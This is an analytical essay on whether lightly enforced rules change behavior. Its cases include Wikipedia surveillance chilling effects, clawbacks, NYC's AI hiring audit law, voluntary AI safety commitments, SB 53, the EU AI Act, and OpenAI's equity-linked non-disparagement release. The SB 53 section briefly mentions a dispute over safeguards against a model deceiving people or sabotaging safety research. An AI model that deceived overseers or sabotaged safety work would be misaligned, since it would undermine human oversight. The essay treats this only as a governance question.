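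Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that combining articles is standard practice because it reduces noise. Penney argued that the best test was the most sensitive articles, such as those on car bombs and dirty bombs, and that views of these articles rose before June and fell afterward. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, replied that Penney's graphs of these articles showed the decline starting in May.

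Counting peaks is a crude test, because a single news event can give an article its busiest month whatever happens later. But Salzberg's point about timing is serious. The Boston Marathon bombing was on April 15, 2013, and two days later ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer plant in Texas. Many people probably looked up bombs and explosives that month and then lost interest. Those are also the subjects people would most hesitate to read about if they feared surveillance, so focusing on sensitive articles does not separate fear from fading interest.

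The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. That left the statistical dispute unresolved. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Tucker, 2021) still concluded that research since Snowden shows a meaningful chilling effect. Tucker and Alex Marthews had found a 5 percent fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms. An effect of about that size on Wikipedia seems more plausible than a loss of a quarter of all views.

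### Clawbacks of executive pay

A clawback recovers pay or equity that someone has already earned or received. In the 2000s, many American companies voluntarily adopted policies that let their boards recover execut bonuses based on accounts that proved wrong, but boards seldom used this power.

The policies nevertheless seemed to work. In 2012, Lilian Chan and colleagues reported that companies issued fewer restatements, which are formal corrections of published accounts, after adopting a clawback. Investors reacted more strongly to these companies' earnings, as if they trusted the numbers more, and auditors charged the companies lower fees. In 2013, Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin also found that financial reporting improved after companies adopted clawbacks.

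Selection is a concern because a board that adopts a clawback may also be replacing its finance chief, hiring better accountants and trying to recover from a scandal. Matching each company with a similar one that has no clawback does not fully solve this problem, because researchers cannot match companies on how determined their boards are to improve the accounts.

Restatements are also a problematic measure of whether clawbacks work, because a restatement is usually what triggers the clawback. Executives who could lose their bonuses have a reason to keep the accounts accurate, but also a reason not to admit a mistake. In an experiment published in 2015, Jonathan Pyzoha found that financial executives with more pay at risk from a clawback were less willing to agree to a restatement, although a strong auditor reduced their reluctance. Fewer restatements could therefore mean better accounts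 or more concealed errors.

In a less encouraging 2015 study, Chan and colleagues found that after companies adopted clawbacks, they inflated profits less through optimistic accounting judgments and more by cutting research, and the total amount of earnings manipulation did not fall. An executive who wants to raise this year's reported profit by $10 million can, for example, underestimate how many customers will fail to pay, or she can cut $10 million from research. Only the underestimate could later lead to a restatement and a clawback.

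This is good evidence that a rarely used rule changed behavior. Executives would have had no reason to switch methods if clawbacks had meant nothing to them, and if the companies had become more honest, they should have used both methods less. But the change was not what shareholders wanted and may have been worse for them, since a company can correct its accounts more easily than it can recover years of lost research.

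Since December 2023, the main American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have a clawback policy that applies even when an executive did nothing wrong. Having a policy therefore no longer marks a company as unusually conscientious, but researchers also have few similar companies without one for comparison.

### Comparison with the experiments

Surveys and experiments agree most closely about void terms. In both, workers and tenants often believed that void terms in their contracts were binding. Both also found little difference between states that enforce noncompetes and states that do not.

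The studies disagree about whether a noncompete works without a reminder. The recruiters ignored their noncompetes until they received a reminder, whereas the surveyed workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often overall. Some of those workers had received reminders from their employers, and many had more to lose than a freelancer hired for an hour. Selection could explain the rest of the difference.

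Selection could also make noncompetes look weaker than they are. A survey of people who signed noncompetes leaves out everyone who refused, and the field experiment suggests that those people take the clause most seriously. Such a survey may also include many employees whom competitors are especially eager to hire, because employers most want to keep them. Nobody knows whether these biases outweigh the opposite bias from employers' tendency to give noncompetes to people who would have stayed anyway.

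The Swiss results resemble those of Tyran and Feld, whose players contributed much more under a mild fine when they had voted for it. Swiss citizens likewise have an unusually direct say in their cantons' laws, but this makes the effect of repeal harder to isolate. Citizens who no longer feel a duty to vote are more likely both to support repeal and to stay home on election day.

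## Audits of AI commitments and laws with little enforcement

There are few surveys like those of workers and tenants for rules about AI companies and businesses that use AI. Researchers have mostly done compliance audits instead. They list a rule's requirements, turn each one into a yes-or-no question, and count the companies that visibly meet it.

Even a perfect audit measures only 1 − v, the share of companies that comply. It can't measure v₀, the share that would not do what the rule requires if the rule didn't exist. Suppose 80 of 100 companies publish safety tests after promising to, and 75 of them were already doing so. The audit would show 80 percent compliance, but the promise changed the behavior of at most five companies. A promise that raised compliance from zero to 20 percent would change at least four times as many, yet the audit would show only 20 percent compliance.

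Audits depend on what companies post online. A company may follow a rule without publishing anything about it, or publish a policy that its engineers ignore.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was due to start enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

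The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 45/60, or 0.75. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio below 0.8 and still comply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a search in the fall of 2023 in which 155 students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of those employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and 14 of these had posted an audit.

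The count does not establish that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only to software used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgment. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one is covered. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

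If the students found no audit, the employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that it did not apply. The employer might also be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result, or it might have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but can't establish that it didn't.

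The compliance rate depends heavily on a number nobody knows. Suppose that the students found every audit and that only covered employers posted one. The 14 audits among the 267 employers would then be consistent with very different rates:

| Share of employers the law covers | Covered employers | Compliance among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 60% | 160 | 9% |

Emailing the employers did not help the researchers much. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

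*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search, which had found 116 audits by early November 2024. These included audits from about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, according to an industry report the paper cites. Such software often screens people automatically, but the law doesn't cover an employer that uses it only to store résumés, so it is still unclear how many of the companies without a known audit needed one.

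The audits that employers posted look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Those clients may have been acting rationally. The maximum penalty for a single violation lasting all year would be $547,500. If an employer puts the chance of enforcement at 1 percent, the expected penalty for hiding a bad audit is about $5,500 a year, while posting the audit could give a rejected applicant evidence for a much larger discrimination lawsuit. The employers whose software most needs auditing are therefore the least likely to publish an audit.

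Even one percent may be too high. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had brought no enforcement actions and that DCWP had received no complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that the lack of complaints meant little. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

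Even so, the law seems to have changed what some employers did. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that employers had stopped using AI in hiring because of it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used screening software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These are anecdotes, and a lawyer's clients are probably more cautious than most employers, but they are direct reports of a change in behavior under a law with no known enforcement. Some employers may therefore have no audit because the law led them not to use AI in hiring.

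Whether this is deterrence or a chilling effect depends on how the employers hired afterward. The city wanted employers to replace biased tools with fair interviews. Some of Schulman's clients worried they would instead go back to recruiting through alumni networks and miss candidates the software would have found. Nobody has measured which happened more often.

A better test may be coming, because DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the agency contacts them. If many more employers post audits while the law's wording stays the same, the most likely explanation will be fear of enforcement, and some of the employers that hadn't posted audits before were probably breaking the law.

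### Promises to the White House

Companies that break voluntary commitments don't face even a nominal fine. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people try to make their models misbehave before release (red-teaming) and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies kept their promises. The commitments remained in place after the change of administration because nobody formally withdrew them.

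Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had itself made public by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each item with sufficient evidence and nothing otherwise. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13 percent.

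Companies did best on things that were cheap or that customers wanted anyway:

| Item | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
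| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its model could do, but any company selling a product would do so anyway. The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, a misleading 92 percent, largely because half the companies made no audio or image models and received full marks by default.

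Security for model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. But a zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. They had promised to publish proof only in the commitment on public reporting. The average of 34 percent for encouraging outsiders to report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it.

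Some of the promises were also too vague to score reliably. The two people who first scored each item agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

It is hard to tell from the scores whether the commitments had any effect, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed and no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's business already fit the commitments better. OpenAI, for instance, had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do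 such testing.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul, and four others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider the risks of its models intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due before a summit in Paris in February 2025.

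When the deadline passed, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one component of the promise. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

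A rough before-and-after comparison is possible here. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so Seoul didn't cause those. Of the other 17 signatories, nine published one within about 19 months. Some would probably have done so anyway, to reassure customers or prepare for legislation. But several wrote their first framework within weeks of a public deadline, and they were probably responding to it. The Seoul promise thus seems to have led some companies to publish frameworks, though that is a smaller achievement than changing how they train models.

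*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scores the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and who is responsible for them. In the March 2026 version, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent, almost triple the median, which implies a median of about 18 percent. The first version found that companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept, say what capabilities would make them pause, or look systematically for unknown dangers.

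Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had promised, while Stelling and colleagues scored them on what a careful industry would do, so an 18 percent score does not mean that a company broke 82 percent of its promises. Stelling and colleagues' study doesn't assess whether companies followed their frameworks, and a company that published an excellent plan and ignored it would score well. The 51 percent figure is the most useful one. At least one competitor had already put each practice behind it in writing, which rules out the excuse that better frameworks are impractical.

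### California's SB 53

In January 2026, California's SB 53 made some of these voluntary documents legally required. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

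The company still chooses what its framework requires, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the standard as adopting a plan and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

Johnston's group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing even that test within weeks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as its first with a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

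OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

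The requirement was never triggered if OpenAI was right, but it was triggered and not enforced if the Midas Project was right. Nobody can count violations until someone settles what the requirement means. A court could now do that, which was not possible when the framework was purely voluntary.

In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about how the company tested advanced models, while the Midas Project's complaint was about the release of a particular model. The wording of the framework therefore remains in dispute.

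The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for a company like OpenAI, which took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, or about $1 million every 40 minutes. A long violation could cost several million dollars, and a public finding that the company had misled people about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development, is consistent with both effects. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios'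 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites the index's reviewers as saying that four of those five companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Competition could explain the retreat as well as legal caution could, but audits of SB 53 should track what companies remove from their frameworks as well as whether they follow what remains.

### Europe before the fines

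The staged start of the EU's AI Act gives some idea of what companies do before a regulator can fine them. The Act's bans on a few uses of AI, such as reading employees' emotions at work, took effect in February 2025, six months before the fines for breaking them.

The year without fines for general-purpose models began in August 2025. From then on, providers of new models had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models also had to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Providers of models already on the market got until August 2027 to comply.

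Many companies took a public position on the EU's code of practice for AI before they could be fined. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing was optional, but it made it easier to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Most signatories had already published safety frameworks or promised to, so the code may not have required much new work from them. The summary of training data that the Act requires would be a better test of the law's effect. AI companies had become secretive about their data, partly because of copyright lawsuits, and had little other reason to publish a summary.

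Once the European Commission could impose fines, its first formal step was to send the requests for information described earlier. The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer, even though a request is not an accusation.

Some companies kept products out of Europe, and critics of European regulation often cite these cases as early effects of the AI Act. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it did not license the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there. Apple also delayed its AI features in Europe that year.

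The AI Act is a poor explanation for either decision. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta's main concern was whether European privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts, which the Irish regulator had asked it to stop doing a month earlier. Regulators were already enforcing that law against Meta, which they had fined €1.2 billion in 2023. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away. They may have added to the uncertainty, but these cases are mainly evidence of what companies do under laws that regulators enforce.

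### The American compute threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California later adopted. Developers had to tell the federal government about the training, their protections for the weights, and their red-teaming results. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations.

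President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had used that much computing power at the time, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of it. In January 2024 the government said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final. Because the reports were confidential, outsiders can't tell how many companies filed one or whether officials acted on what they learned.

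If the threshold had discouraged large models, models should cluster just below it. No cluster is apparent, but one would be hard to see because most companies don't disclose how much computing power they use, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Meta did disclose that it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. That was well below the American threshold but almost four times the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks and imposes extra duties.

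At least one developer seems to have passed the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations while the order was still in force. Elon Musk said in early January 2025 that xAI had finished the main training of Grok 3 with ten times the computing power of Grok 2, and outside estimates put the total at several times the threshold. It is not publicly known whether xAI reported the training run to the government.

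A reporting duty was unlikely to make any developer limit its training. A developer that spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to write a report, and one that stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, to avoid the paperwork would risk selling a weaker model. SB 53 attaches more duties to the same threshold, but a developer that stayed below it today would have to compete with companies that use far more compute.

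## OpenAI's threat to cancel departing employees' equity

From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they would lose their vested equity unless they signed a release. Those who signed promised never to disparage the company or reveal the agreement's terms. OpenAI says it never canceled anyone's equity. Researchers could not audit this rule the way they audited the promises to the White House, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about it until an employee refused to sign.

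### What employees had to sign

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units of a holding company, Aestas, whose value depended on OpenAI's. By default, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest over the next three. Under Aestas's governing agreement (Aestas, LLC, 2023), departing employees' units would fall to zero unless they signed a general release of claims within 60 days.

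A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but the one that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing employees also barred them, with no end date, from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They had to keep the release's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except close family and professional advisers, and they were liable if any of those people talked. The release also required them to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, which it defined to include the company's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". If OpenAI could establish a breach, it could take back their equity and recover its legal fees.

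OpenAI could therefore cancel the units of someone who refused to sign, or recover the units of someone who signed and then criticized the company. It could benefit without doing either. Employees could avoid immediate cancellation by signing, so few people ever found out whether OpenAI would cancel units over a refusal.

The secrecy clause helped keep employees silent. In the model of silent employees described earlier, people grow bolder as they see critics go unpunished. But someone who had signed OpenAI's release could not warn colleagues what to expect, or tell them that the company had backed down when challenged. Outsiders who noticed that former employees rarely criticized OpenAI could easily have concluded that those employees had no complaints.

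The promise had no end date, so breaking it would also have become more expensive as OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025.

The deadline added pressure. Employees had 60 days to sign a release, but the document expired after seven. Vox found that when one employee asked for another week to review it, OpenAI insisted on the seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book". California requires employers to allow at least five business days for consulting a lawyer about a separation agreement, so seven days was roughly the legal minimum.

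OpenAI also controlled who could sell their equity. Because it is a private company, employees cannot sell on a stock exchange and usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organizes. The Aestas agreement let the company's manager decide who could take part. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead wrote that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

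This was a more credible threat than cancellation, because OpenAI could carry it out by leaving a name off a list. The former employee would still own his units but might never be able to turn them into money. OpenAI could also still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The Aestas agreement contained other powers that could worry a critic. The company could buy out former employees at "fair market value" whenever it liked. It could also reduce some people's units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", but only after removing them from Aestas for one of several listed reasons. This power was narrower than Vox reported, since Vox described it as covering any employee whom OpenAI fired. However, one of the listed reasons was a good-faith finding by the company that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and it might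 well have thought that about a prominent critic.

### Would a court have enforced it?

No court ruled on the release, but employees had good arguments against it. Those who had agreed to sign a release of claims could say that OpenAI had no right to add a lifelong ban on criticism, especially when it offered them only equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that the Aestas agreement required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

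Under California law, a separation agreement that restricts disparagement must state that the employee may still discuss unlawful conduct at work. OpenAI's release had exceptions for sexual harassment and for rights that employees cannot waive, but it did not include this general statement, so the ban on disparagement was probably at least partly unenforceable.

An employee would have needed a lawyer to work this out, and then more money to prove it. The release required private arbitration, split the arbitrator's fees between the two sides, and generally let the winner recover its legal costs from the loser. So even a former employee who would probably win risked losing the equity and paying OpenAI's legal costs.

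### A week in May 2024

The threat became public on May 17, 2024, days after two leaders of OpenAI's safety research resigned. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that the exit agreement forbade former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives or acknowledging that the agreement existed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the language dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

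On May 22, Vox published documents that made the apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release, and Altman had signed the Aestas agreement. A signature doesn't prove that an executive read every page, so Altman may not have known about the threat, but the OpenAI representatives who emailed departing employees understood it and used it.

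On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, unless OpenAI had promised not to disparage them in return.

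### Evidence that the threat worked

The threat almost certainly got people to sign. Vox reported that most former employees gave in. The lack of a comparison group matters less here than in other cases, because few people would accept a lifelong ban on criticism in return for nothing. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in 2023, wrote after OpenAI released him from the ban that he had signed only to protect his vested equity.

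It is harder to tell how many people would have criticized OpenAI if they hadn't signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticize the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

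His refusal gives a rough idea of how strongly someone had to feel to resist. If he thought he had an even chance of losing $2 million, refusing made financial sense only if his freedom to speak was worth more than $1 million to him. Others could have cared enough about warning the public to value that freedom at several hundred thousand dollars, and still signed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired that spring, has said he too turned down nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign. But we cannot tell from two known refusals how many people wanted to refuse.

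Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI renounced the threat a few weeks after he left, probably before his 60 days had run out, so we can't tell from his case whether the company would have canceled his units without the publicity. OpenAI said it had never taken away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which suggests that others had missed the deadline without losing their equity. If so, the provision was already an unenforced rule, but employees deciding whether to sign had no way of knowing that.

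Former employees became more outspoken after the release. On June 4, 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Hilton and Kokotajlo were among those who signed by name. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a court for permission to file a brief opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. Several of them had left before OpenAI gave up the threat.

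Fear of losing their equity may have kept some of them quiet until then, but the scandal and the plan to restructure the company also gave them new reasons to speak. Kokotajlo had never signed the release, so the change in policy did not free him from it. Jan Leike, one of the safety leaders who had just resigned, had already written on May 17, six days before OpenAI sent its memo, that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

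Most former employees who received the memo did not comment publicly at the time, perhaps because they had nothing critical to say or had other reasons to stay quiet.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the rule the agency had used against KBR. According to Whistleblower Network News, they complained that the non-disparagement clauses did not exempt disclosures to the SEC. VCPost's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC to Investigate 'Restrictive' NDAs* (2024) adds that they accused OpenAI of making employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

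The 2024 release supports only part of this. It expressly allowed people to give information to any state or federal agency, although this permission was several pages away from the ban on disparagement. The whistleblowers may have been objecting to other agreements or earlier versions.

Their point about rewards fits the release better. In one paragraph, signers waived any money they might receive if a government agency pursued certain claims on their behalf. In another, they waived any recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. Since the SEC pays rewards from its own fund, a lawyer could argue that signers remained eligible for one. An employee without a lawyer could easily have thought they were ineligible and seen less reason to risk reporting.

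The SEC has not announced any case against OpenAI over the agreements. The complaint is also weak evidence of how many people the agreements silenced, because it came from people who did go to the authorities.

### Other reasons for silence

Some former employees probably stayed quiet out of loyalty. Almost all of OpenAI's staff had sided with Altman when the board fired him in November 2023, and many people don't want to embarrass friends who still work at the company. Loyalty would explain why so many recipients of the memo said nothing, but not why Hilton signed.

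Former employees with equity also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. If a former employee owns $2 million of equity and their public criticism lowers its value by 1 percent, they lose $20,000. They would lose this money even if no clause penalized criticism and OpenAI promised never to cancel equity.

Confidentiality better explains what people left out when they did speak. OpenAI employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and the memo did not end that duty. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted, for example, that the people who signed *A Right to Warn* accused the company of recklessness but gave few details. People can't give the public much evidence of recklessness if they aren't free to describe what happened at the company.

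Fear for one's career is another likely reason. Six of the 11 current and former OpenAI employees behind the letter were anonymous, and four of those six still worked there. The two anonymous former employees may have worried about their equity, their next job or both. Aschenbrenner had already alleged that OpenAI punished him for raising concerns. The blogger Zvi recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner said the company told him a memo about security was the reason it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

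More recently, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the fall of 2026. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers warned in an open letter that their firing could have a "chilling" effect on other employees, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

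Their colleagues could become more cautious without knowing who is right. If OpenAI fired the researchers for their opinions, employees have reason to fear voicing their own. If it fired them for breaking a confidentiality rule, employees may still doubt that they can raise a safety problem without breaking the rule themselves. OpenAI has enforced this rule, unlike the equity threat, so it could do more to discourage employees from speaking.

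The equity threat therefore probably silenced some people, but many others would have stayed quiet without it. A survey could help by asking former employees what they wanted to say, what they feared, and whether the memo changed their minds. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey like this in 2025 or 2026, and the people with the most to fear might not answer one.

### Whether the memo ended the threat

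The recruiters in the field experiment responded quickly when their firm released them from a noncompete, but OpenAI's former employees had more to lose and more reason to be suspicious.

The memo may not have been legally binding. The release allowed amendments only in writing signed by both sides, and OpenAI had just sent a message. CNBC reported that OpenAI promised not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, which is not quite the same as deleting them. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI punish someone for relying on such a public promise, and trying to do so would also hurt the company's reputation badly. A cautious person might still have preferred a signed amendment.

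The memo also left OpenAI with other powers over former employees:

| What OpenAI could do | What it promised in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancel units because someone had not signed | Never to do so |
| Recover units because someone had criticized it | Not to do so, though mutual non-disparagement clauses remained in force |
| Sue someone for revealing confidential information | Nothing |
| Exclude someone from a tender offer | No firm commitment, though it expected former employees to remain eligible to sell |
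| Buy someone out at "fair market value" | Nothing |

In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also let current and former employees take part in tender offers on equal terms. This removed much of the immediate worry, but OpenAI still decides when employees can sell. In a notice about unauthorized sales, OpenAI (2025) wrote that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. Private companies commonly have such restrictions, and OpenAI has an ordinary business reason for them. But former employees who still hold equity depend on the company's goodwill, and some may avoid offending it.

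People who were free to speak also had trouble proving it. Outsiders can't tell from silence whether someone is bound by a secret agreement, because people who are bound can't say so and people who aren't may never think to mention it. After the Vox reports, some people in AI safety suggested that those without a secret agreement publish a dated statement saying so, and take it down if that changes.

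These statements help outsiders infer who is still bound only if most people who are free make them. Suppose OpenAI has 100 former employees, and mutual clauses still bind ten of them. If only ten of those who are free publish a statement, 90 people stay silent, and 11 percent of them are bound. If 80 publish one, 20 stay silent and half of them are bound, so silence is much stronger evidence of a binding clause. A handful of OpenAI's former employees confirmed their release, which showed that the memo was real but gave outsiders little information about everyone else.

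Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of its past employees from their non-disparagement clauses. The exception for mutual clauses could matter more than the number of people it covers suggests, because senior people are the most likely to negotiate such a clause and often know the most about how a company makes decisions.

### Anthropic's agreements

The scandal led people to ask whether other AI companies had similar terms. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had begun removing the clauses in June, and McCandlish promised it would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also said anyone who had signed one was free to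 reveal it, and admitted that some agreements had been unclear on this.

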